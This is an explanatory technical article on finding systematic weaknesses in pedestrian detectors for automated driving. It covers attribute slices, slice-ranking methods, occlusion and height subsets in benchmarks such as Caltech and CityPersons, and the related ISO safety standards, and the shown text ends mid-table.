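# Testing pedestrian detectors by attribute: how annotated data exposes systematic weaknesses

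## Pedestrian detectors and what average scores hide

A pedestrian detector is a program that marks the people in a camera image. Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars need this information to decide when to brake or steer around someone. Almost all current detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of images in which the pedestrians are already marked. Engineers usually judge a detector by its average score over a set of test images. That score can be high even if the detector keeps missing one kind of pedestrian, such as people half hidden behind parked cars. Automotive researchers, many of them in publicly funded German projects, look for such gaps by recording the properties of each pedestrian in the test images and comparing how often the detector finds people with different properties.

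### How a detector gets its score

For every object it finds in an image, the network outputs a box, a category such as pedestrian or truck, and a confidence score. Some detectors mark the exact pixels of each person instead of drawing a box. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an article from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, describes the confidence score as a measure of how likely the category is to be correct. The developer chooses a confidence threshold and discards every detection below it. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more pedestrians but also mistakes more lamp posts and rubbish bins for them.

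Scoring compares a detector's output with the ground truth, the reference annotation of where the pedestrians are. The usual measure of agreement between a predicted box and a true one is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. With a shift of 20 pixels, it drops to 0.33. A common rule counts a pedestrian as detected if a predicted box reaches an IoU of at least 0.5, and each predicted box can count for only one pedestrian. How strict the rule should be depends on the purpose. Fraunhofer points out that rough localisation may be enough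 if the car only needs to detect that someone is there, but not if it has to steer close past the whole body.

After matching, every labelled pedestrian is either a hit or a miss, and every predicted box without a partner is a false alarm. The standard measures follow from these counts:

- Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds: hits / (hits + misses).
- Miss rate is the remainder, 1 − recall.
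- Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right: hits / (hits + false alarms).

If a test set contains 200 pedestrians and the detector outputs 210 boxes, 180 of which match, then recall is 90%, the miss rate is 10% and precision is about 86%. False alarms matter because a car that brakes hard for nothing may get hit from behind. Raising the detector's confidence threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so benchmarks tend to combine results from several thresholds into one number, such as the log-average miss rate.

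### How a gap disappears in the average

In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 pedestrians, 300 (3%) wear dark clothing at night. The detector finds 95% of all pedestrians, but only 60% of these 300.

| Group | Pedestrians | Detected | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothing at night | 300 | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 9,700 | 9,320 | 380 | 96.1% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

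A pedestrian in the small group is about ten times as likely to go undetected as anyone else, and the group accounts for almost a quarter of all misses. None of this is visible in the bottom row. Even if the detector missed all 300 pedestrians in the group, overall recall would still be 93.2%. Closing the gap completely would raise current overall recall by only 1.1 percentage points, and the developers could get the same gain by doing slightly better on the easy cases.

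The average also depends on who is in the test set. If the same group made up 10% of the pedestrians, the same detector would score 92.5%. A difference between two published scores may therefore come from the images rather than the detectors. A test set collected mostly by day also overstates how well a detector will perform in a car that also drives at night.

Fraunhofer says that a single averaged metric reveals little, if anything, about a model's weak points. It gives a pedestrian detection rate of over 99% as an example of an ordinary safety expectation, which the networks of the time did not meet. But the same problem would remain at 99%. A detector would still miss 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, and it matters a great deal whether those misses are scattered at random or nearly all fall on one group.

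### Attributes, slices and systematic weaknesses

Researchers need to record more than a box around each pedestrian to find out which kinds of cases a detector misses. An attribute is a labelled property of a pedestrian or a scene, such as clothing colour, pose, how much of the body is hidden, or the time of day. Researchers call attributes collectively semantic metadata, meaning descriptions in terms a person understands. A slice is the set of all pedestrians in a dataset who share an attribute value or a combination of values.

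Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, put this into simple notation. Each pedestrian *i* gets an error *eᵢ*, which is 0 if the detector's output for that person was good enough and 1 if not. The error rate of a slice *S* is then the average over its members:

ē(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ eᵢ, summed over all *i* in *S*

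The goal is to find slices where ē(S) is significantly higher than the error rate of the whole dataset, as in the invented example, where ē(S) is 0.40 and the overall rate is 0.05.

This condition alone is too easy to satisfy. Anyone can group all the missed pedestrians into a slice and report an error rate of 100%, which tells the developers nothing new. The members of a slice need to have something in common besides the detector's failure, so Gannamaneni and colleagues write slices as rules over attributes, for example "male, and between 90 and 100% occluded". A systematic weakness is then a slice that a person can describe in words and on which the detector does reliably worse than its average. The difference has to be reliable because the detector can do badly on a slice of twelve pedestrians by chance.

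These attribute tests mostly compare recall or miss rate. Precision is harder to break down by clothing or pose because a false alarm doesn't correspond to a real pedestrian with attributes to label.

Several methods search for weaknesses without labelled attributes. They use a neural network to group similar-looking images and report the groups with many errors. These groups can reflect real weaknesses, but somebody then has to look at the images and guess what they have in common. Gannamaneni and colleagues object that developers who do not know what the images share cannot tell which new ones to collect for retraining. With a description such as "pedestrians in dark clothing at night", developers know which images to look for.

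The second reason for plain words, which matters more to safety engineers, is that they can check a weakness against the operational design domain (ODD) if both are described in the same vocabulary. The ODD is the engineers' advance description of the conditions in which a driving system has to work, such as road types, weather, light and the other people in traffic. Poor recall at night, for example, is a serious defect in a car that its maker approves for night driving, but is irrelevant to a shuttle that only runs by day.

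The check can also lead to a narrower domain. Fraunhofer suggests, as an example, restricting a pedestrian detector to people who are between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres from the vehicle and less than 50% hidden. Such limits reflect what the network can do, but people outside them will still be on the street. The rest of the vehicle therefore has to cope with a child who is 70% hidden, perhaps by driving more slowly past parked cars or by using other sensors.

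If researchers choose the attributes beforehand, they will find only weaknesses that those attributes can describe. For example, they won't discover that a detector fails on people carrying umbrellas if nobody labeled umbrellas.

### What the safety standards require

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for car electronics from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers malfunctions such as a failed chip or a programming fault. But a car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed, for example if its detector overlooks a pedestrian in a dark coat. ISO (2022) covers this case in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which means a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when certain conditions, called triggering conditions,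 activate it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The inaccurate perception is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that led to the mistake are the trigger. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, mentions another case from the standard, in which detection algorithms ignore a skateboarder who moves faster than the walking pedestrians in the training data.

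Work under ISO 21448 includes identifying performance insufficiencies and their triggering conditions, and evaluating their effects. Testing by attribute helps identify both. A systematic weakness is evidence of a performance insufficiency, and the attribute values that define the slice are candidates for the triggering condition. They are only candidates because "dark clothing" may simply tend to occur with the actual trigger, and because a miss in one image does not necessarily lead the car to do something dangerous.

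ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both older standards to AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is more provisional than a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no minimum recall for pedestrians because ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too quick to change, for such detailed requirements. Each project must instead build its own assurance argument, which is a structured case, supported by evidence, that the AI in the vehicle is safe enough.

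*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide for the British standards body BSI, uses a stop-sign detector to illustrate some concrete duties of developers. They must define the input space, meaning the range of situations and images the system will face. If the detector meets its safety requirements in only part of that space, they must report this to the team responsible for the larger system. They must also record the known insufficiencies with the regions of the input space where they occur, and a list of weak slices is already close to this format.

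In Hawkins's example, the detector must find the stop sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. It must also maintain a set average score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage and obscuration. Hawkins wants data for each viable combination of these, and the levels he lists multiply out to 1,728 combinations. Pedestrians vary in many more ways than a flat, red, stationary sign. In the example, a check of the data shows too few images with heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones.

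ISO calls this kind of coverage completeness. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an incomplete dataset that lacks night-time images although the vehicle is meant to operate at night. According to *PCICF*, the specification mentions diversity of pedestrian size, age and pose in the training and test data, a requirement that can't be checked without labels for those attributes.

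Both documents are due to change. A new edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. On 7 October 2026 the same committee registered the first two parts of a full ISO 8800 standard, with definitions in *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* and general requirements in *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*.

### KI Absicherung and the projects after it

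Much of the German work on testing detectors by attribute grew out of KI Absicherung (roughly "AI assurance"), a project that ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022 as part of an initiative of the German car industry association, the VDA. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, the project had a budget of €41 million, of which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action contributed €19.2 million. Volkswagen led the consortium, and Fraunhofer IAIS coordinated the scientific work. The 24 partners included Audi, BMW and Opel, large suppliers such as Bosch, Continental and ZF, several technology firms, and eight research institutions. Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance* lists 28 partners, probably because it also counts three external technology companies and the firm that managed the project.

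Carmakers had established procedures for showing that a conventional system is safe, but these did not carry over easily to machine learning. *KI Absicherung*, the project page of fortiss, another participating research institute, describes the plan to work out a complete example of a safety argument for one complex AI function, pedestrian detection. Pedestrians were a sensible choice because they are among the most vulnerable people in traffic, vary widely in size, pose and clothing, and appear in crowded and confusing city scenes. A method that works for pedestrians has a fair chance of also working for other objects, such as trucks.

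One subproject worked on how to verify whether the AI meets its safety requirements and, in the words of Fraunhofer IKS, "if so, under what conditions". Where the AI could not meet them at all times, the researchers wanted to disclose the remaining risks. This work required test images with detailed labels, so the project produced its own synthetic street scenes. Another subproject dealt with standards bodies and certification authorities, and the partners planned to take their results to the committee behind ISO/PAS 8800. Fraunhofer IAIS, which took part in the project, credits it with an industry consensus on how to build a safety argument from evidence, but agreement on a method does not mean that any detector has been approved.

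The rail project safe.trAIn, subsidised by the German government, funded part of the later research on the same methods. It developed test procedures and safety evidence for AI in driverless regional trains, which also have to detect people on the track. Siemens led the project with a consortium of 17 partners, and Railway-News put the budget at €24 million. Global Railway Review's *AI project to facilitate the advancement of driverless regional trains launched* lists KI Absicherung among the projects that safe.trAIn built on. The project was originally due to finish at the end of 2024, but the record of the final report by VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, gives its dates as 1 January 2022 to 31 March 2025.

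On the road side, the direct successor is Safe AI Engineering, which is to run from March 2025 to February 2028. The German Aerospace Center's *Trustworthy autonomy* gives its budget as €34.5 million, half of it public money. The partners have again chosen pedestrian detection, this time in three use cases of increasing complexity. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, they want to cover the whole life of the AI function, including monitoring after it is on the road. The consortium now includes the German Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute and TÜV AI.Lab, and one of its stated aims is to help authorities approve such systems.

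## From annotated pedestrians to a list of weak groups

The analysis that researchers in these projects use starts from a table with one row for each pedestrian in the test images. Gannamaneni and colleagues proceed roughly as follows:

1. Choose the attributes and the levels each one can take, such as bright or dark for clothing.
2. Record these attributes for every pedestrian.
3. Run the detector on the images.
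4. Enter the result beside the attributes, as an IoU value or as a hit or miss.
5. Compute the error rate of each slice.
6. Rank the slices.

### A table of eight pedestrians

This example uses eight invented pedestrians and two attributes, clothing colour and occlusion (whether something hides part of the body). The IoU threshold for a hit is again 0.5.

| Pedestrian | Occluded | Clothing | IoU | Result |
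|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | bright | 0.88 | hit |
| 2 | no | bright | 0.79 | hit |
| 3 | no | dark | 0.83 | hit |
| 4 | no | dark | 0.71 | hit |
| 5 | no | dark | 0.42 | miss |
| 6 | yes | bright | 0.64 | hit |
| 7 | yes | dark | 0.37 | miss |
| 8 | yes | dark | 0.00 | miss |

The detector misses three of the eight, so the overall error rate is 37.5%. Two attributes with two levels each give eight slices, four with one condition and four with two. These are the five that contain a miss:

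| Slice | Pedestrians | Misses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occluded, dark clothing | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Occluded | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Dark clothing | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Not occluded, dark clothing | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Not occluded | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The slices overlap. Pedestrian 8 belongs to the top three, so one miss raises three error rates. The top slice also contains only two people, so detecting one more would lower its error rate to 50%.

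Reducing the IoU to a hit or a miss loses some information. Pedestrian 5, whose box was imprecise, counts the same as pedestrian 8, whom the detector did not find. Developers who keep the IoU column can change the threshold later. At 0.4, pedestrian 5 becomes a hit, and the error rate for unoccluded people in dark clothing drops to zero.

### Choosing the attributes

The partners in KI Absicherung took their attributes from an ontology, a machine-readable description of the things that can appear in a domain, their properties and the values those properties can take. *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications* (Herrmann, Witt and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The ontology defines the system's limits, as an ODD does, and also lets engineers design test sets for particular safety questions. The paper demonstrates this with a synthetic test set for a scenario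 like those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety.

*Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), the supplier Valeo's final report on the project, describes how the ontology was developed. The partners started from the six-layer scenario model of Pegasus, an earlier German project, and also looked at Euro NCAP scenarios and known difficult cases. After several workshops and a three-day hackathon in March 2020, they had ten sub-ontologies by the end of that year. Valeo merged these into one ontology and checked whether it was practical by using it to describe the simulated pedestrians in the project's synthetic images. Valeo later wrote a program that turns the ontology into a form for entering each pedestrian's properties.

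In *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022) count 22 sub-ontologies in the published work. They note that the ontology is neither public nor described in detail, so outsiders can't easily check it for gaps. Guneshka was an author of both papers, though.

*Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets* (Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues, 2023) contains a simplified version for pedestrians. It covers gender, skin colour, age, four hair colours, seven clothing colours, and whether the person is bald or has a beard, a goatee, glasses or a hat. It includes such fine details because nobody knew in advance which of them affect detection. For their 2025 search for weaknesses, Gannamaneni and colleagues used a shorter list: gender, skin colour, age, bright or dark clothing, blur, occlusion and size. They added "construction worker" for a railway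 dataset because people often work beside the tracks in those images.

How finely each attribute is divided also matters. A single "occluded" label puts someone with a hidden foot in the same slice as someone with only their head visible, which can hide a severe weakness in detecting the latter. Finer levels separate these cases but leave fewer people in each slice. Gannamaneni and colleagues divided size into ten levels with equal numbers of pedestrians.

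Some attributes can be computed from the pixels or existing annotations, without extra labelling. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, examined 21 attributes and computed many of them this way. One of their new measures, boundary edge strength, describes how clearly a person's outline stands out from the background. It is low for someone in a black jacket in front of a dark building. Other attributes, such as fog intensity, have to come with the dataset.

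If the researchers leave out an attribute that matters, its effect can appear to come from another attribute. Without the occlusion column in the table of eight, dark clothing would look like the problem, with an error rate of 60%, and developers might collect more images of people in dark coats. With the column, they can see that the detector misses only one in three dark-clothed people in full view, slightly below its average error rate.

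The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which researchers moved a pedestrian around a simulated street. As expected, the network did better when the pedestrian was nearby, but its performance was not symmetric across the scene. Distance could not explain the asymmetry, so a table with distance as its only attribute would have missed part of the cause.

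An attribute with a very strong effect can also fill the whole ranking. Gannamaneni and colleagues removed small pedestrians before their search, partly because size would have hidden the effects of other attributes and partly because nobody can reliably judge a person's age or clothing from a few blurred pixels. They also considered small pedestrians less relevant to safety because most are far away. But a person close to the car can also look small if a parked van hides most of their body, and the search leaves out such cases.

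### Why pedestrian attributes support only recall

If the detector mistakes a lamp post for a person, that false alarm belongs to neither the "dark clothing" nor the "bright clothing" slice. Precision can't be calculated for these slices without a count of false alarms, so Bayzidi and colleagues use only recall for properties of individual pedestrians.

Attributes of the whole scene, such as fog level, do apply to false alarms, because every false alarm occurs in some image. If the foggy images contain 80 pedestrians and the detector produces 60 hits and 15 false alarms, recall is 75% and precision is 80%. Bayzidi and colleagues combine the two into the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.77 here.

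Researchers could also label false alarms with attributes, such as "lamp post" or "poster of a person". Gannamaneni and colleagues decided against this because the vocabulary would have to cover nearly every object or object part that can appear in a street. They study only misses, which they consider often more critical. This restriction matters when developers try to fix a weakness, because they can raise recall for people in dark clothing by lowering the confidence threshold, and the slice table won't show the extra false alarms.

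### How many slices there are

Nine attributes with two values each give 9 × 2 = 18 slices with a single condition. There are 36 ways to choose two of the nine attributes, and each pair has four combinations of values, which adds 144 slices for a total of 162.

Adding combinations of three attributes brings the total to 834, and allowing combinations of any length brings it to 3⁹ − 1 = 19,682. Attributes with many levels also increase the number. The six two-valued attributes that Gannamaneni and colleagues used for one road dataset give 72 slices, counting single attributes and pairs, and adding size, which has ten levels, raises this to 202. With so many slices, some will look weak by chance.

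### Ranking the slices automatically

Sorting by error rate alone would fill the top of the list with tiny slices. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, therefore rank each slice *S* by a score that also takes its size into account:

score(S) = α · (ē(S)/ē − 1) − (1 − α) · (n/|S| − 1)

Here ē(S) is the error rate of the slice, ē the overall error rate, |S| the size of the slice and n the size of the dataset. The first term grows with the slice's error rate, the second penalizes small slices, and the weight α sets the balance between them. The whole dataset scores 0, and SliceLine lists only slices that score higher and meet a minimum size, by default 32 rows or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. It starts with single conditions and adds more one at a time. An extra condition cannot add members or misses to a slice, so if "occluded" is too small, SliceLine can skip every combination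 that includes it. It also calculates the highest score that any narrower slice could reach, and stops adding conditions if this is too low for the final list. This pruning avoids most of the computation and still guarantees finding the true top slices, which earlier methods based on sampling or rules of thumb could not.

The choice of α can change the result. Gannamaneni and colleagues set it to 0.95. With that value, and ignoring the minimum size, the table of eight gives scores of 1.43 for occluded people in dark clothing, 0.66 for occluded people and 0.54 for people in dark clothing. With α = 0.5, the default in Sagadeeva and Boehm's algorithm, SliceLine, the order reverses. People in dark clothing score 0 and the other two groups have negative scores, so SliceLine would report no weakness.

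Gannamaneni and colleagues considered at most two conditions at a time and mostly required an error rate of at least 1.5 times the average. They had so few attributes that they did not need the pruning. One of their tests used Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on BDD100k, a large collection of driving images. The average error rate was about 5.7%. These slices came out on top:

| Rank | Slice | Pedestrians | Estimated error rate |
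|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not blurry, occluded | 319 | 22.1% |
| 2 | Not blurry, dark clothing | 508 | 21.0% |
| 3 | Not blurry, adult | 466 | 14.7% |
| 4 | Not blurry | 773 | 12.6% |
| 5 | Not blurry, male | 582 | 12.6% |

All five contain "not blurry", so they are not five separate discoveries. Adding "male" to the "not blurry" slice does not raise its estimated error rate, whereas adding occlusion or dark clothing raises it a lot. It is also odd for a detector to do worse on sharp images. The labels may be part of the reason. In a manual check, the model that assigned "not blurry" was right only about half the time, so someone still has to look at the images behind such a list.

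### Testing hypotheses by hand

*ScrutinAI* (Haedecke, Mock and Akila, 2022) presents a tool for this kind of inspection, built as part of KI Absicherung. The tool runs in a browser and loads the attribute table together with the images and the detector's stored output. An analyst can filter the table with a typed query, plot attributes against each other, select a group of points in a plot and open the images behind them. Analysts are meant to work in a loop, in which they notice something, form a hypothesis, narrow the data to the cases that would confirm or refute it, and report the result to the people who develop the model and the data.

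Their case study used a detector trained on the project's synthetic images. The dataset sorted pedestrians into safety categories, and a miss in category 1 was the most serious. The analysts searched for unoccluded category 1 pedestrians that the detector had missed and found 40. They then plotted where these pedestrians appeared in the image. All but four were at the edges, where the frame cut most of them off, leaving them barely visible. The label "unoccluded" was correct because no object stood in front of them, but treating them as the most critical cases had made the detector look worse than it was.

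The analysts also found a real weakness. The detector missed some large pedestrians, including one standing in the middle of the image, even though it could find people sitting in a tree or hiding behind one. Haedecke and colleagues report that the developers used both findings to improve the next release.

An automatic ranking could have listed the 40 misses as a weak slice without revealing that many of them came from a questionable safety category. But an analyst tests only the ideas that come to mind, so most of the hundreds of possible slices will go untested. The two approaches work well together, with the ranking supplying candidates for the analyst to check.

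### Searching without labels

DOMINO and Spotlight, two methods from 2022, look for clusters of similar images on which a model makes many errors, and need no labelled attributes. They compare images by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent them. Spotlight takes embeddings from the last layers of the model under test, and people have to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. DOMINO uses embeddings from CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text, and generates a description of each cluster.

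Such methods can find a weakness that nobody thought to label, but the obvious feature shared by a cluster may not be the cause of the weakness. Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues give the example of a cluster where everyone wears a red shirt. An expert might conclude that red shirts are the problem, when the actual cause is a combination of several properties.

Gannamaneni and colleagues compared the methods on 202,599 photographs of celebrities, using a model meant to recognise a person in each. Complete attribute labels showed that the model often failed on people in hats, with an error rate of 69% for women in hats. DOMINO's top cluster contained 11,726 images and 64% of the model's misses, but it was too broad to point to one cause. Its descriptions included "a photo of the vocalist person", which would not help a developer decide what images to collect. Spotlight's top cluster contained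 4,050 images and had no description. The researchers could not tell from sample images what set either cluster apart.

This comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and it used portraits instead of street scenes. They also judged the clusters partly by their overlap with the slices from the attribute table, which disadvantages methods that also find groups outside those attributes. The model failed on 92% of the images in Spotlight's top cluster, a higher rate than for women in hats. This may only be because Spotlight uses errors to form clusters, but the images may also share a property that the labels don't cover. Anyone who identifies that property can add it to the table as a new attribute and test it like any other.

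## Height and occlusion in pedestrian benchmarks

Researchers compared detectors by pedestrian size and occlusion long before they looked at clothing or age. Size and occlusion are easy to record because size is the height of the bounding box and occlusion needs only a second box around the visible part of the body. *Pedestrian Detection* (Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, 2012) established this approach with the Caltech Pedestrian Dataset, which consists of about ten hours of video filmed during ordinary driving around Los Angeles. Annotators marked about 2,300 different people across 250,000 frames. When part of a person was hidden, they drew one box around the visible region and another around the whole body, guessing where the hidden parts were.

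Dollár and colleagues sorted pedestrians by height into near (80 pixels or more), medium (30 to 80) and far (under 30). About 69% were medium. They classed occlusion as partial up to 35%, heavy from 35 to 80%, and full above that. The sixteen detectors they tested missed nearly everyone who was far away or heavily occluded. They therefore based their main comparison on a "reasonable" subset of people at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35% hidden, and the score on this subset became the usual headline result.

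*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) uses the same limits for 5,000 images from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) uses slightly different ones for 47,300 images from 31 European cities. The finer CityPersons subsets below follow the definitions in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025), a KI Absicherung paper that first appeared in 2022.

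| Dataset | Subset | Height in pixels | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Reasonable | 50 or more | up to 35% |
| Caltech | Near | 80 or more | none |
| Caltech | Medium | 30–80 | none |
| Caltech | Partial occlusion | 50 or more | 1–35% |
| Caltech | Heavy occlusion | 50 or more | 35–80% |
| CityPersons | Reasonable | 50 or more | up to 35% |
| CityPersons | Bare | 50 or more | up to 10% |
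| CityPersons | Partial | 50 or more | 10–35% |
| CityPersons | Heavy | 50 or more | over 35% |
| EuroCity Persons | Reasonable | over 40 | under 40% |
| EuroCity Persons | Small | 30–60 | under 40% |
| EuroCity Persons | Occluded | over 40 | 40–80% |

KITTI, another driving benchmark, describes occlusion in words instead of percentages. *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (cvlibs, 2012) defines its "easy" pedestrians as fully visible and at least 40 pixels tall, and its "moderate" ones as at most partly occluded and at least 25 pixels tall.

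Pedestrians outside the chosen subset still appear in the images. Dollár and colleagues treat them as ignore regions, where neither finding nor missing a person affects the score. A detector could therefore miss everyone who is half hidden behind a parked car and still get a perfect score on the reasonable subset.

### The log-average miss rate

All three benchmarks summarise a detector with the log-average miss rate (LAMR). The evaluator lowers the confidence threshold step by step and reads off the miss rate at nine levels of false alarms per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. LAMR is the geometric mean of the nine values:

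LAMR = exp( (1/9) · Σ ln mr(f) ), for f = 10^−2, 10^−1.75, …, 10^0

Here mr(f) is the miss rate at the threshold where the detector comes closest to *f* false alarms per image without exceeding it. An invented detector might produce these values:

| False alarms per image | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 40% | 28% | 20% | 14% | 10% | 7% | 5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

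The ordinary average is 14.4%, but the LAMR is 10.0%, the same as the miss rate at 0.1 false alarms per image. Dollár and colleagues found that the LAMR and this miss rate are usually similar for real detectors too.

Because the LAMR is a geometric mean, it depends on the ratio by which each miss rate changes. Halving the first miss rate, from 40% to 20%, lowers the LAMR to 9.2%, and so does halving the last one, from 2.5% to 1.25%, although the first change detects 20 more pedestrians in every hundred and the second only about one more.

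The false-alarm rates that LAMR covers are also high for a car. Braun and colleagues recorded 20 images per second, so even the strictest level allows a false alarm every five seconds, and the loosest allows 20 per second. They write that driver-assistance systems can accept a detection rate of about 90% if false alarms are practically zero. Tracking objects over several frames removes some false alarms, but LAMR scores each image separately.

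### Scores in 2012 and since

The first column below shows the best result for each subset among the sixteen detectors of 2012. The second shows the results of the strongest all-round version of Faster R-CNN that Braun and colleagues trained. The third shows the daytime scores of the top-ranked detector, submitted in March 2020, on EuroCity Persons' *Detection benchmark*, which no longer accepts entries.

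| Subset | Caltech, 2012 | EuroCity Persons, 2018 | EuroCity Persons, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 51% | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| Small (Caltech: medium) | 77% | 17.1% | 9.5% |
| Occluded (Caltech: heavy) | 93% | 33.9% | 21.6% |

The datasets differ in image quality and limits, so the drop from 51 to 4.2% doesn't measure progress on a single test. Comparisons within a column are safer. The score for heavily occluded people was less than twice the reasonable score in 2012, but is five times the reasonable score in the last column. Detectors have improved on both groups, but the relative gap is now larger. At night, the leading entry scored 6.6% on the reasonable subset, 11.9% on small pedestrians and 23.1% on occluded ones.

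Newer results are harder to compare. Shastry's *Favoring One Among Equals Not a Good Idea Many to One* (2024) reports a miss rate of 3.7% on EuroCity Persons. On CityPersons, Feifel and colleagues list F2DNet, a 2022 detector, at 8.7% on the reasonable subset and 32.6% on the heavy one. Wizwand's *Pedestrian Detection on CityPersons highly occluded (HO)*, a leaderboard compiled from papers, gives 37.4% for the method in *CLIP-Guided Adaptable Self-Supervised Learning* (2026). That is worse than F2DNet's figure, but the method pre-trains networks for many tasks involving images of people and was not designed specifically for occlusion. *DensePed-Lite* (2026), whose detector does target occlusion, reports gains in recall, mainly on partly hidden pedestrians, but recall can't be ranked against LAMR scores. In the results that use LAMR, miss rates for heavily occluded people are still several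 times as high as those for the reasonable subset.

### Why measures of occlusion disagree

In Caltech, the hidden share is 1 minus the area of the visible box divided by the area of the full box. CityPersons uses the same two boxes but obtains them differently. An annotator draws a line from the top of the head to the middle of the feet, and a program builds a full box around it with a width of 0.41 times its height. The visible box is the tightest one around the person's pixels, which were already marked in the underlying images. (Zhang and colleagues define the "occlusion ratio" as visible area divided by full area. This is really the visible share, so it has to be subtracted from 1 before their limit of 0.35 makes sense.)

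The fixed width can make a fully visible person count as occluded. If someone is 100 pixels tall, the full box is 41 pixels wide, but the person may be only 25 pixels wide when seen from the side with their legs together. The visible box then covers 2,500 of 4,100 pixels, or 61%, so the formula gives an occlusion of 39%, which is enough to exclude the person from the reasonable subset.

Boxes can also miss real occlusion. A signpost in front of someone's chest hides part of the body, but the visible box still stretches from one arm to the other, so the measured occlusion is zero. Feifel and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the pixels that belong to the person and dividing by the area of the full box. But a body never fills its box, so even someone in full view scores well below 100%, and the score varies with pose.

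For EuroCity Persons, annotators estimated the full extent of each person and assigned one of four occlusion levels: none, low (10–40%), moderate (40–80%) or strong (over 80%). All these methods involve some guesswork, because nobody can see exactly where a person's feet are behind a car. A score for pedestrians labelled 35% hidden in one dataset therefore doesn't carry over exactly to another.

A single occlusion percentage also doesn't show which part of the body is hidden. In Caltech, the legs are usually hidden, because most obstacles stand on the ground. Braun and colleagues found that pedestrians with hidden heads were particularly hard to detect, and suggest that such cases were too rare in the training images. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) links a hidden joint anywhere on the body to a higher miss rate.

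### What pixel height measures

A pedestrian's height in the image depends on body height, distance and the camera. For a simple pinhole camera, the relation is

h = f · H / d

where *h* is the height in pixels, *H* the person's real height, *d* the distance and *f* the focal length expressed in pixels. The Caltech camera had an *f* of about 1,000. An adult of 1.8 metres appears 50 pixels tall at 36 metres, and so does a child of 1.2 metres at 24 metres. A "small pedestrian" slice therefore mixes distant adults with closer children.

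The same limit also corresponds to different distances in different datasets. Feifel and colleagues calculate that a person 1.7 metres tall and 22 metres away is about 190 pixels tall in CityPersons but only 77 in Caltech. By the same arithmetic, the 50-pixel limit of the reasonable subset corresponds to about 84 metres in CityPersons and 34 metres in Caltech. The CityPersons headline score therefore includes many people who are much too far away to require an emergency stop.

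Distance is also correlated with occlusion. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports that a detector missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians in KITTI but only 3% of visible ones. The occluded pedestrians were farther away on average (16.9 metres against 13.2), so distance may explain some of the gap. Comparing miss rates within narrow distance bands would separate the two effects.

### Sorting errors by their consequences

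Feifel and colleagues argue that a pedestrian directly in front of the car matters more than one in a distant crowd, and that the reasonable subset can exclude the nearby pedestrian while including the distant one. They use the pixel labels in CityPersons to sort errors into eight categories, five for missed pedestrians and three for false alarms. A pedestrian is a candidate for occlusion if their own pixels fill less than 60% of the full box. Further rules then determine what is hiding them.

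| Category | Rule | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental occlusion | Objects such as cars or signs dominate the box (threshold 70%) | 364 |
| Crowd occlusion | Other people hide the person (threshold 50% of the person pixels in the box) | 438 |
| Ambiguous occlusion | Objects and people both contribute; limits relaxed by a factor of 0.75 | 130 |
| Foreground | Clearly visible, at least 190 pixels tall | 348 |
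| Background | Clearly visible, under 190 pixels tall | 1,269 |
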